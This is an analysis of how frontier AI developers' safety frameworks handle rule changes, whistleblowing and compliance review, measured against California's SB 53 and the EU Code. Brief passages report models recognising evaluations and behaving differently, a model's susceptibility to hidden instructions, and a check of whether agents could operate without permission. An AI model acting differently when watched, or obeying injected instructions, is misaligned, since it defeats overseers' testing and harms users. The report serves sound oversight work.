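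It is harder to judge how much Meta loosened its rule on pausing development, because the old rule was less absolute than its label. In 2025 Meta already planned to look for safeguards during a pause, and development could resume once it had found adequate ones. Meta most clearly loosened its limits on who may handle a dangerous model. The 2025 edition strictly limited access to a critical model to "a small number of experts", and access to a high-risk one to a core research team. In the new edition Meta promises "heightened access controls" for both, without saying how many people may have access. On this change, Meta says in its log only that security processes will be commensurate with the threshold.

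Meta also broadened its main standard for a high or critical rating, replacing "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to". A model substantially contributes if it is a material factor in the outcome, so Meta can no longer avoid a critical rating just by arguing that an attacker could have managed without its model. Meta added loss of control as a risk category as well. More models should therefore reach the upper levels, but reaching them has milder consequences. Whether the framework is stricter overall depends mainly on how demanding Meta's two officers are when they decide whether a safeguard works.

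The log has gaps too. Meta promises to include a justification when it modifies the framework, but the April 2026 entry describes what changed with little explanation of why. The log also omits Meta's changes to the cyberattack outcomes. In 2025, one of these outcomes was a break-in, automated from start to finish, at a large company with best-practice security. The 2026 version is narrower in that it requires large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, but broader in that it assumes only typical security.

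Meta's log also jumps from the "initial version" of 3 February 2025 to version 2.0. AGORA's database holds an unofficial copy of a version 1.1, listed with the same February date. The matching dates suggest a small correction soon after publication, but the log should have recorded it.

The bigger problem is that Meta disclosed the change after deciding on it. Until April 2026, its framework did not require anyone to approve changes. Meta added the requirement that two officers confirm updates in the same edition that replaced "Stop", so those officers confirm any future change to the rules that limit their own discretion. With a good log, the public could see if the officers loosened the framework again, but the log would not stop them.

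### What Microsoft's log leaves unclear

Microsoft keeps a shorter log than Meta and is better at giving reasons, but it can be difficult to tell from the log whether a rule became stricter or looser. One entry for February 2026 reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". This adjustment halved the minimum frequency of explicit discussions of how the framework might need to improve. Microsoft promised one every six months in the February 2025 edition and now promises one at least every twelve months.

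Another entry covers in-depth testing for dangerous capabilities, which Microsoft says it adjusted "to align with emerging industry standards". Microsoft used to repeat these tests at least every six months. It now repeats them after a material change to a deployed model's risk profile, such as significant fine-tuning (further training on specialised data). The new rule makes some sense, because retesting an unchanged model may reveal little. Microsoft also still does its lighter screening every six months, which could lead to deeper tests. But the old rule did not depend on anyone noticing a change, and outside tools can make a model more dangerous even if its developer leaves it alone.

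The shift to a twelve-month cycle also shows an awkward side effect of regulation. A company whose own rule is stricter than a law or code requires can relax it to the minimum and accurately describe the change as alignment. Microsoft's revision was stricter in some respects, since it added two categories of risk, another round of screening after the later stages of training, and a 30-day publication deadline. In 2025 Microsoft had promised to publish updates upon adoption only "where appropriate".

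The log has no separate entry for the 30-day deadline, or for Microsoft's removal of a reference to automated monitoring of a model's "chain-of-thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Both presumably fall under the last entry, "Other edits and additions for clarity and transparency". Microsoft may well still monitor that reasoning, but readers can no longer learn this from the framework.

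### What the law requires when a framework changes

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year, update it as appropriate, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The Act does not define "material", and it does not require anyone to approve changes or keep a running log of them.

The 30 days run from the modification, so a company could relax a rule, act under the relaxed version and publish it afterwards. The Act also requires companies to comply with their own frameworks, but a company that expects to miss a commitment can avoid a violation by changing the commitment first, provided that it explains the change in time. Having to publish an embarrassing justification may be some deterrent, but the Act does not require the justification to be a good one.

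The EU Code is more demanding about records. Signatories include a change log with every update, giving the version number, the date, and how and why they changed the framework. They also assess the framework when they have reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy, or their adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. They must give the European Commission's AI Office access to an updated framework within five business days of confirming it. The public may see much less, because the Code calls for publishing only a summarised version, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

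xAI's June 2026 edition is a useful test of both. Removing the only numerical conditions for release is a material modification on any ordinary reading. xAI published the new text, but xAI justifies the revision there only in general terms, saying that it may change its approach as it gains experience. SB 53 does not say that the justification has to appear in the framework itself, so a separate statement would be enough. The June edition also has a date but no version number or log, although xAI signed the Code's safety and security chapter. xAI may have sent the AI Office a fuller copy with both. Californian law focuses on what the public can read and the Code on what the regulator receives, so a company could satisfy the Code and still leave outsiders comparing documents by hand.

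Meta promises "timely" publication, and SB 53, if it covers Meta, sets a 30-day deadline for material changes. Microsoft's deadline already matches the Act's. Amazon's promise to revisit its framework annually is close to the Act's requirement, which also lets a company review its framework and leave it unchanged.

### How the comparison companies handle changes

Anthropic had the strictest rules of the seven under version 2.2 of its policy, as METR quotes them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Anthropic also committed to updating the public version before any change took effect and to recording the differences in a change log. Employees and outsiders could therefore read a new rule before the company began to rely on it. Neither SB 53 nor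 any of the four companies' frameworks guarantees this.

Anthropic has revised its policy often despite demanding approval rules. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them published between February and July 2026. The approval rules also did not prevent the February 2026 rewrite from changing what Anthropic had promised about pausing development. Anthropic has committed to logging all further changes on its website and in the policy. Readers need that log more than they would at a company that revises its framework yearly, because new versions arrive every month or two.

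At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the company's standard decision-making process. In practice, the chief executive or a designee can approve both a release and a change to the conditions for release. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially" update it. Version 2 dates from April 2025, so the first yearly review was due in April 2026, four months before Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the document.

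Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to updating the document at least once a year, and sooner if it has good reason to doubt the framework's adequacy or its own adherence to it. Each update begins with an assessment of both. The wording closely follows the EU Code, and the commitment is firmer than Amazon's because outsiders can see an update but not a decision to leave the text unchanged. Version 3.0 appeared in September 2025, so the next update was due by September 2026.

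Google DeepMind's approval rule is weaker. The "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the updated version and the assessment, but Google DeepMind does not say which bodies these are or that they must approve the changes. Its framework is stricter about releases, for which it required such a body to find the safety case adequate.

### Grades

The grades below are for change approval alone. Anthropic's refers to version 2.2, as before, and Google DeepMind's to version 3.0.

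| Company | Change approval | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Absent | Nobody |
| Meta | Assigned | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Microsoft | General | Nobody, though the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews |
| Amazon | Absent | Nobody |
| Anthropic | Independent | Board of directors |
| OpenAI | Assigned | Chief executive or a designated person |
| Google DeepMind | General | Nobody, though governance bodies review |

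Microsoft's grade is the most debatable. Its framework has the Chief Responsible AI Officer review changes, which would earn an assigned grade if the provision were about review. But the provision is about approval, and Microsoft does not require anyone's agreement to a change. Replacing "reviewed" with "approved" would earn the assigned grade. Microsoft could earn the independent grade if it also established that the officer has no part in building models.

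Amazon and xAI have the same grade, although Amazon has not changed its framework since February 2025 and xAI has replaced its own three times. The lack of an approver has so far mattered more at xAI, because each new version was a chance to remove a commitment. The real test of Amazon's framework will be its first revision, because Amazon has not committed to explaining its changes or showing that anyone senior agreed to them.

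## How staff can report that the framework is not being followed

When a company breaks its safety framework, its own staff are usually the first to know. An engineer may see a team run a required evaluation on an outdated version of a model, or learn that someone has switched off a safeguard the company still describes to the public. Outsiders may never find out unless the engineer has a way to report the problem.

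### Noncompliance, incidents and whistleblowing

A noncompliance report is about the company's own conduct, while an incident report is about a model that caused harm or nearly did, for example by helping a user break into a hospital's network. Whistleblowing to a government means giving a regulator or the police information about either kind of problem.

A channel built for reporting incidents is poorly suited to reports of noncompliance. Incident reports need to reach engineers who can fix the model quickly, and some have legal deadlines. According to the California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if the threat is imminent. Noncompliance is usually less urgent and more awkward to report, since staff have to accuse colleagues or a manager. An incident team might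 also close the case because it found no harm, even though the company skipped a test it had promised to run.

One event can call for both an incident report and a noncompliance report. If a model escapes from a test environment, the escape is an incident, and skipping a check that would have exposed the weakness is noncompliance. Under Microsoft's framework, employees, customers and outsiders can report vulnerabilities, incidents and problems with a model's performance through one set of channels. The framework separately describes how employees can raise concerns about the framework itself.

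### What makes a channel usable

A usable reporting channel must explicitly cover breaches of the framework and have at least one recipient who is not the subject of the complaint. Anonymity helps, but on a small team the details of a complaint may reveal who made it, so staff also need protection from retaliation.

Staff who report a problem also need a reply. Without one, they cannot tell whether the company investigated and found nothing or ignored the report, so they have no good basis for deciding whether to take it further.

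The table applies these tests to the frameworks of the four companies.

| Test | xAI | Meta (planned) | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers breaches of the framework | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anonymous reports | Only in monitoring of released models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protection from retaliation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recipient who is not the subject | None identified | Partly | Not specified | None identified |
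| Feedback to the person reporting | No | Regular updates | Not specified | No |

### Microsoft and Meta

Of the four frameworks, only Microsoft's directs staff to a working channel for reporting breaches. Microsoft encourages all employees to report concerns about the framework and its implementation through existing internal channels, which include an anonymous option. It promises to protect those who do, and its annual companywide course on business conduct promotes speaking up.

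Staff may already know about existing channels, and the people who run them have probably handled complaints about powerful managers before. The Future of Life Institute cites Microsoft, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as an example of openness about internal whistleblowing systems. But an investigator who normally deals with expense fraud may be unable to judge whether a team tried hard enough to bring out a model's dangerous capabilities. Microsoft does not say in its framework who receives these reports, whether they can call on technical experts, or whether the person reporting will learn the outcome.

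Meta describes a more detailed procedure in its April 2026 framework, but was still "developing" it at the time. It plans to let employees report, confidentially or anonymously, noncompliance with the framework and any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Meta plans to send the person who made the report regular updates on its status and any steps taken. It will protect employees who report noncompliance in good faith and those who refuse to take part in unlawful conduct.

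Meta gave almost the same description for the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute collected evidence for the index until 3 June 2026, so the protocol was probably still unfinished then. In the meantime, Meta's staff have its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, which Meta calls comprehensive but has not published. Meta's public Code of Conduct mentions the policy but does not link to it.

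The weakest part of the plan is who receives the reports. Every report will ultimately go to Meta's internal governance function and to both officers who run the framework. If an employee reports that the Director of Alignment and Risk skipped an assessment, the Director will receive the complaint. There is a case for including the officers, since they can fix problems. They also could not simply suppress a report, because the governance function, which reviews risk management and oversees product teams' compliance, will see it too. But Meta makes no exception for complaints about the officers themselves, and its board does not receive the reports. The Future of Life Institute scored Meta 0 out of 10 on whether it has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. Meta could solve most of the problem by not sending officers reports about themselves and by adding a board member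 to the recipients.

### Amazon and xAI

Amazon's framework gives staff no channel for reporting breaches of it. The closest provision is an incident response process for reported safety problems, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. An appendix on security describes a culture of "see something, say something", "when in doubt, escalate" and "no blame". Amazon presents these principles as part of its protection against security threats, though an employee could reasonably apply them to a skipped evaluation. The framework gives no contact for reports and does not promise anonymity.

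In a submission published by the OECD, Amazon answered yes to a question about outside expertise and ways for third parties to report risks, incidents or vulnerabilities. Those mechanisms are for outsiders. A general company ethics channel could partly fill this gap for staff, but Amazon's framework does not direct them to one or establish that they can report breaches of the framework there.

xAI used to do better. In its December 2025 framework, xAI allowed employees to "anonymously report concerns about nonadherence, with protections from retaliation". It gave no recipient and did not promise feedback, so the provision was thin, but an employee who noticed a breach could point to it. A separate passage said that employees had whistleblower protections when raising imminent threats to public safety with government agencies.

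xAI removed both passages in June 2026. The new text does mention employees, because xAI added "employee escalation" to the ways in which its risk owners may learn of critical incidents or imminent threats. In December the equivalent list had only testing, automated monitoring and public comments on X. xAI's staff therefore gained a recognised role in reporting dangerous events and lost their recognised role in reporting that the company had broken its rules.

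The June text mentions anonymous reporting only under post-market monitoring, which is collecting information about a model after release. It lists "(anonymous) reporting channels" among the methods xAI may use, alongside user feedback and searches of public forums. The purpose of these channels is to find out whether a model has become too risky. An employee might be able to use one to report a skipped test, but xAI does not promise to set one up.

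xAI has not published a policy elsewhere that fills the gap. The Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at xAI, though for an earlier edition of the index the company had described a designated overseer, a ban on retaliation and confidentiality for those who report. The institute gave xAI an average of 1.0 out of 10 for the quality of its policy, against 4.7 for Meta. That seems a little harsh on one point. xAI scored 0 for explicit protection of staff who report breaches of a safety framework, although its December framework, still in force when the institute collected its evidence, offered exactly that in one sentence.

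### What SB 53 guarantees

Some staff have rights under Californian law regardless of their company's framework. SB 53 bars a developer from retaliating against a covered employee for telling the authorities that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. According to Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the law also protects internal reports and requires companies to post notices of employees' rights. SB 53 also requires an internal channel through which covered employees can raise the same two concerns anonymously. The company must update the person each month on its investigation and response.

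Under the second ground, a covered employee can report with legal protection that a large developer has broken its own framework, because doing so also breaks the Act. This addresses a weakness in ordinary whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2024 asking for a right to warn the public. The risks that worried them were not illegal. Skipping a safety test was not usually illegal either until SB 53 made it so for the largest developers.

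The Act's main limit is its definition of a covered employee. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, the Act protects employees involved in risk assessment, safety management or incident response. An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, made or accepted narrower wording in the weeks before it passed. The change left out thousands of low- and mid-level staff, as well as freelancers, temporary workers, outside partners and board members.

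The person who notices a breach often works in a role that SB 53 does not clearly protect. For example, a software engineer on the launch team may be the only one to see that the released model differs from the version the safety team tested, or a contractor who writes test questions may know that nobody ever ran them. A framework provision can cover everyone, as Microsoft's does for its employees, and this is the best reason to include one even where SB 53 applies.

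The Act also covers a narrow range of subjects. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide from a publisher for California lawyers, lists "internal safety failures" among the protected subjects. That summary is loose, because a failure that breaks no commitment and creates no catastrophic danger would probably fall outside both grounds. A vague framework also makes the ground for reporting broken commitments less useful, since staff cannot report the breach of a commitment that the company never made. When xAI removed its numerical conditions for release, it also removed two of the clearest breaches that an employee could have reported.

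*Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that the Act gives developers with lower revenue lighter duties than large ones (Kodama and Chen, 2026). According to CEB, the Act also protects staff at both groups of developers from retaliation. xAI stated in December 2025 that its framework complied with the Act, which suggests that it considers itself covered. If it is covered, it must run an anonymous channel for its safety staff, even though it no longer mentions one. Amazon's framework predates the Act, so it doesn't show whether Amazon considers itself covered.

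Meta's planned protocol closely follows the Act, including the wording on "specific and substantial danger" and the promise of status updates. If the Act covers Meta, the company has had to provide a reporting channel since 1 January 2026, three months before it described its protocol as unfinished. Its existing complaint policy may have met the requirement, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the policy.

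The EU Code adds little that staff could rely on. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers about the company's whistleblower protection policy every year and making the policy easy to find, perhaps on a website. Microsoft's annual course comes close to this. xAI signed the chapter containing these examples but has no public whistleblower protection policy.

### How the comparison companies handle reports

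Anthropic has the strongest provision on who receives a report. Version 3.4 of its policy keeps the post of Responsible Scaling Officer and requires that reports go to that officer and to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Reports can be anonymous, and Anthropic commits to investigating them promptly, documenting its findings and protecting the people who make them. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

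The quarterly updates are valuable because managers know the board will hear if they dismiss a complaint too easily. Anthropic's separate policy on noncompliance, revised in February 2026, also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help those who have noticed something odd but are reluctant to accuse anyone.

Staff can only report what they can see, and Anthropic has slightly restricted what its staff can see. Until July 2026 it promised to share unredacted versions of its risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models, with all staff who hold regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted version. Anthropic justified the change by its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. The 200-employee minimum is still far higher than anything the four companies guarantee.

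The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 0 out of 10 both for acknowledging reports within seven days and for giving feedback within three months, but 10 for letting investigators and anonymous reporters communicate securely. Anthropic also scored 0 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. The board-member rule seems to partly address that criticism, but it covers only the Responsible Scaling Officer, not the chief executive.

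OpenAI's public Raising Concerns Policy, last updated in January 2026, scored 10 on both deadlines. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it commits to acknowledging reports within seven days and sending updates within 30. The company said that the policy covers breaches of its safety framework, and that staff can report to a board member, compliance, legal, human resources or an independent third party. Investigators can look into senior management without management's approval, and can consult the company's AI experts under confidentiality safeguards. However, OpenAI did not list misleading statements to regulators or the public about its models among the concerns covered, or former employees among the people protected from retaliation.

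Google DeepMind has not published its own policy on reporting concerns. Google's Code of Conduct lists channels for raising concerns and bans retaliation against employees and the company's wider workforce. Based on Google's survey answers, the institute gave it 10 for protecting reports about breaches of a safety framework and 8 for having an impartial recipient, the highest score of any company on that item. The institute gave it only 2 for making the policy accessible. Google may therefore have a better system than it has published, but outsiders have to rely on the company's description.

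### Whether staff would use the channel

Even a well-written reporting policy is of little use if employees expect retaliation for using it. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. It has since told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses allow reports made internally or to regulators, and that it uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific mutual agreements.

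Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned product feature and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that this was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages other staff from speaking up. In a Fortune opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, treats further dismissals that year as evidence against self-regulation. Koch is an advocate, and the dismissals alone do not establish that OpenAI punished anyone for reporting a breach of its framework.

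An emergency arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Meta, from promoting her memoir about the company, with fines of $50,000 for each breach. Meta brought the case under a non-disparagement agreement she signed on leaving. The case is not about AI safety, but an employee deciding whether to report a skipped evaluation could reasonably take it as a warning. Meta scored 0 on whether it explicitly states that such agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. Anthropic's policy commits it not to use non-disparagement terms that would stop people from publicly raising safety concerns, and Meta could add a similar promise to its protocol before finishing it.

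### Grades

The grades below are for noncompliance reporting. They also reflect policies that companies have published outside their frameworks, but not rights that exist only under SB 53. Anthropic's grade is for version 3.4 of its framework.

| Company | Noncompliance reporting | Where a report goes |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Absent | No channel described |
| Meta | Assigned | Governance function and the two officers, once the protocol is in force |
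| Microsoft | Assigned | Existing company channels |
| Amazon | Absent | No channel described |
| Anthropic | Independent | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive, with a board member for complaints about the officer |
| OpenAI | Independent | Several recipients, including board members and an outside party |
| Google DeepMind | Assigned | Google's company channels |

Meta's grade is generous because its staff may not yet be able to use the channel, but the company has committed in writing to specific recipients. xAI's December 2025 text would have received the general grade because it allowed reports without identifying a channel or recipient.

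Microsoft could probably reach the independent grade by adding one sentence, if the people who receive its reports already work outside model development. Google DeepMind could reach it by publishing the policy that Google described in the survey. Amazon would reach the assigned grade if the next edition of its framework referred to a company channel and confirmed that the channel covers breaches of the framework.

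## Who checks that the framework is followed

A reporting channel works only if someone notices a breach and is willing to report it. A compliance review doesn't depend on that, because the reviewer looks for breaches.

Companies describe many checks in their frameworks, but most are not reviews of whether the company follows its framework. The table shows separately who does each check and what they check.

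| | Checking a model | Checking the company's compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | A safety team tests whether a new model can find software flaws | Internal auditors check whether the safety team ran that test on schedule |
| Outsiders | A specialist firm tries to make the model give dangerous advice | An outside auditor checks whether the company hired the firm when it had promised to, and acted on the findings |

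Almost all the "third-party" language in the four companies' frameworks concerns outsiders who check models, so it does not amount to external compliance review.

An internal check can also look independent because outsiders wrote the test. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes how scientists at Meta ran PropensityBench, a set of simulated high-stakes situations, on the company's Muse Spark model before its release. Researchers at the university and the company Scale AI wrote the test, but the check was internal because Meta ran it and reported the results.

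### What the four companies promise

Microsoft has the strongest provision. Its framework is subject to the company's wider corporate governance procedures, including "independent internal audit and board oversight". Internal auditors at large listed companies usually report to a committee of the board, so the managers they audit cannot easily suppress a finding.

Microsoft does not say how often its auditors will examine the framework, whether they have technical help, or whether anyone outside the company will learn the result. It could keep its audit commitment without ever auditing the framework, as long as the auditors were free to do so. An auditor can confirm from records that a six-monthly screening took place, but would need technical help to judge how thorough it was.

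Microsoft's promise to use qualified third parties covers assessments of its models, not of its compliance with the framework. The third parties will sometimes test a model directly and sometimes only review tests that Microsoft's staff ran. Internal experts independent of the development team decide when to involve them, and Microsoft will disclose their part "where applicable". Reviewing Microsoft's tests comes closer to checking compliance, because poor testing would breach the framework, but the reviewer would have no reason to examine Microsoft's other commitments.

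Outsiders check some of Microsoft's conduct against rules it did not write. The company publicly lists the standards its products have been certified against, including ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such certification shows that a company can let outsiders examine its internal processes without giving away its secrets.

Meta describes more layers of oversight than Microsoft but connects them less clearly to its framework. It uses a "Lines of Defense" model, which usually means that the teams doing the work manage the risks, specialist risk and compliance staff oversee those teams, and internal auditors check both. Meta does not say which of its teams fill these roles, but it says that an internal governance function periodically reviews its risk management practices and oversees product teams' compliance, with enough access and resources to do this well. A mandatory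 review before each launch verifies that safeguards are in place, and the board oversees product and regulatory compliance.

The governance function's reviews probably cover the framework, since it is a risk management practice on any ordinary reading. But Meta never says so, and the people with the most dangerous models are in a research lab, not a product team. Meta does expressly promise to assess its adherence to the framework as part of the framework's periodic update. The two officers who run the framework confirm that update, so they judge whether the company has followed the framework.

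Meta involves outside experts "where appropriate" in identifying threats, assessing risks and attacking models. Meta decides when that is, and the experts' work does not include checking whether the company follows its framework.

Amazon makes its safety framework part of its Responsible AI Governance Program so that the whole company can see how far staff are adhering to it. That is useful, but a shared record might show that a test is three months overdue, and somebody would still need the job of reading it and asking why. Amazon gives nobody that job and sets no interval for doing it. The specialist firms and academics it brings in attack models to find dangerous abilities, rather than check whether staff follow the framework. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* also carries Amazon's own account of how it uses its safety framework to assess its Nova models.

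In December 2025, xAI had more provisions for checking compliance than Amazon. Its risk owners periodically audited the framework's implementation, and it said it might publish a regular review of its adherence. It also said it might give unredacted versions of what it published to government agencies or vetted outside red teams (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses). An agency that received an unredacted adherence review could have checked it, so this was the closest any of the four companies came to external compliance review, but xAI did not commit to publishing or sharing one.

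In June 2026 xAI replaced all this with "ongoing legal and compliance reviews", which are meant to ensure that its risk management functions adhere to the framework. That is the right aim, but xAI does not say who conducts the reviews, how often, or who receives the results.

| Company | Insiders who check compliance | Outsiders who check models |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Unidentified staff, through "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" | Expert red-teaming, possibly by outsiders |
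| Meta | Internal governance function, with board oversight | Outside experts "where appropriate" |
| Microsoft | Internal audit, with board oversight | Qualified third parties |
| Amazon | Nobody identified | Specialist firms and academics |

None of the four companies promises to have an outsider check whether it followed its framework. xAI does support its security standards with SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which independent accountants examine whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. These evaluations cover who can access xAI's systems, but not whether xAI assessed the risk of its models helping to make a weapon.

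### Can a risk owner audit their own area?

xAI's abandoned arrangement raises a question that will come up again, because it is the cheapest kind of compliance review a company can set up. The person responsible for reducing a risk also audits whether the company carried out the framework for it.

An audit by a risk's owner counts as compliance review. If the owner of cyberattack risk went through xAI's commitments and found that nobody had repeated a test after a model update, they would know what the test was for and could have it run the same week. An auditor from the finance department might not realise that the update mattered.

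The audit is much less likely to catch problems with the owner's own decisions. An owner who skipped a test to meet a launch date has already decided that skipping it was reasonable, and will probably conclude the same when auditing it. For this reason, auditors do not normally audit work they were recently responsible for. xAI's scheme would also have had no obvious auditor for commitments that belong to no particular risk, such as protecting staff who report breaches.

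Having each owner audit a colleague's area would have been an easy improvement. The owner of biological risk, for example, would have none of their own decisions to defend when auditing cyberattack risk, although both owners might still report to the executive who wants the model released. On the four-grade scale, xAI's December provision rates "assigned" at best, because it gave the duty to a role but did not say who held it. Its June provision is general.

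### What outsiders have checked so far

Two of the four companies have published detailed accounts of outside work on their models. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes how two organisations, which Amazon's staff call "auditors", assessed what was then the company's most capable model. Nemesys Insights examined weapons risks, and METR examined whether the model could automate AI research.

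Nemesys selected 120 prompts on biology, and three specialists scored each answer blind. Nova Premier refused 17 per cent of the prompts and partly deflected another 18 per cent. It directly answered the remaining 78 prompts, including 44 that the specialists had marked as ones it should definitely not answer. Nemesys concluded from this limited study that the model had an ability necessary but not sufficient to cross Amazon's threshold for biological weapons.

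METR read the full records of six tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, and rescored the model's solutions by hand. It also read logs from Amazon's simulations of high-stakes research. It found that the model had not crossed the threshold, but noted that Amazon's content filters had been on during the simulations and recommended repeating some with the filters off.

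In summary, Krishna and colleagues write that external reviewers "concur that the model remains safe for public release", but the findings they report are narrower. Nemesys looked at biology and METR at automated research, while Amazon's own security teams tested the model's ability to help with cyberattacks. Nobody outside Amazon appears to have judged the safety of the model as a whole.

The outside work on a later model was more substantial. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli et al., 2026) reports a Nemesys study with nearly 800 participants. The study placed the model below the overall weapons threshold but found that the model meaningfully improved the planning of radiological attacks, so Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring. METR again found no breach of the threshold for automated research. It said it relied mainly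 on results Amazon had shared, along with information that helped it rule out badly inadequate testing and put an upper bound on how long Amazon had used the model internally before release.

That last item touches on the company's conduct, but METR wanted it in order to estimate the model's risk. An auditor of compliance would have used different evidence. Amazon promises to evaluate models during training as well as before deployment, to review the results during the launch process, and to tell three senior recipients when a model exceeds a threshold. The Nova reports provide little or no evidence that it did so. Somebody decided that the improvement described in the radiological finding did not cross the threshold, so Amazon did not have to send those recipients a special report. A good first question for a compliance reviewer would be who made that decision and what they had read.

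Checks on a model also lose their use when the company retires the model. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) reports that Amazon is scaling back models including Nova Premier to concentrate on a new frontier model. Amazon will need new outside tests for that model, but a review of how well it followed its procedures would have remained more useful.

Meta published some unflattering findings from outside testers. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being evaluated more often than any model Apollo had previously observed. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Meta followed up and found that this recognition affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them concerning dangerous capabilities.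 An outside red team found a few ways around the model's safeguards, most of which Meta fixed before launch. Gray Swan, a security company, found Muse Spark more vulnerable than the other models it tested to instructions hidden in the material a model reads.

The report on Muse Spark is more reassuring about compliance than Meta's framework, which requires only "appropriate consultation with relevant teams". Legal, policy, risk and compliance teams took part in the model's review, which ended with sign-off on its risk levels. These teams were all internal to Meta, but at least some of them probably worked outside the lab that built the model.

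Three months later, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covered governance in a single paragraph that does not identify the decision-makers or the teams they consulted. Meta had promised that its preparedness reports would detail the internal processes that led to a recommendation to deploy. It may regard the later document as an update that did not need to repeat those details, or it may be starting to drift from its commitment. Nobody outside Meta is responsible for determining which explanation is correct.

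It is unclear whether Meta's first release of Muse Spark followed the framework in force at the time. Meta gave early versions to a small percentage of users before general release, and cites the new framework's provisions for "controlled deployments". But the new framework is dated 7 April 2026, about when Meta released the model, so the early exposure probably began under the 2025 edition. That edition restricted access to a high-risk model to a core research team, and Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards.

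Meta may have followed its framework. It says that it assessed the early versions of the model and switched on chemical and biological safeguards before anyone used them, and those versions may have been less capable than the final one. But checking this would mean establishing which edition of the framework applied on which date, and the outsiders hired to attack the model had no reason to look into that.

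Meta has also accepted outside scrutiny that its framework does not require. Along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, it took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies could start operating without permission. METR had more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations. The exercise doesn't fully fit either column of the first table, because METR examined the companies' internal arrangements but assessed them against its own questions rather than each company's promises. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

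### What the law requires of outside assessment

Under SB 53, a large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. Both clauses concern the risks of models rather than compliance with the framework, and the Act does not require developers to use third parties. An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor to examine their compliance every year from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed.

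The Act prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Meta's promise that its reports "will show how we are meeting" its standards therefore has legal weight if the Act covers Meta. A company can still avoid the risk of making a false statement by saying nothing about its compliance.

According to the California State Assembly analysis, late amendments exempted assessments of models that companies use internally from the public disclosure rules. Companies instead send confidential summaries of them to the state's emergency services office, which gives a government body something to check, but the companies write the summaries. New York's RAISE Act goes a little further by creating an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will assess large developers and report annually.

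The EU Code is the most demanding of these texts on outside testing. Signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators assess a model's systemic risks, unless the model is at least as safe as one already shown to be safe or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. The search could be a public call open for 20 business days, for example. Amazon, Microsoft and xAI have all signed the chapter containing this rule, but Amazon and Microsoft leave themselves more discretion in their own frameworks. xAI mentions "human expert red-teaming" in its June text without saying whether the experts come from outside the company.

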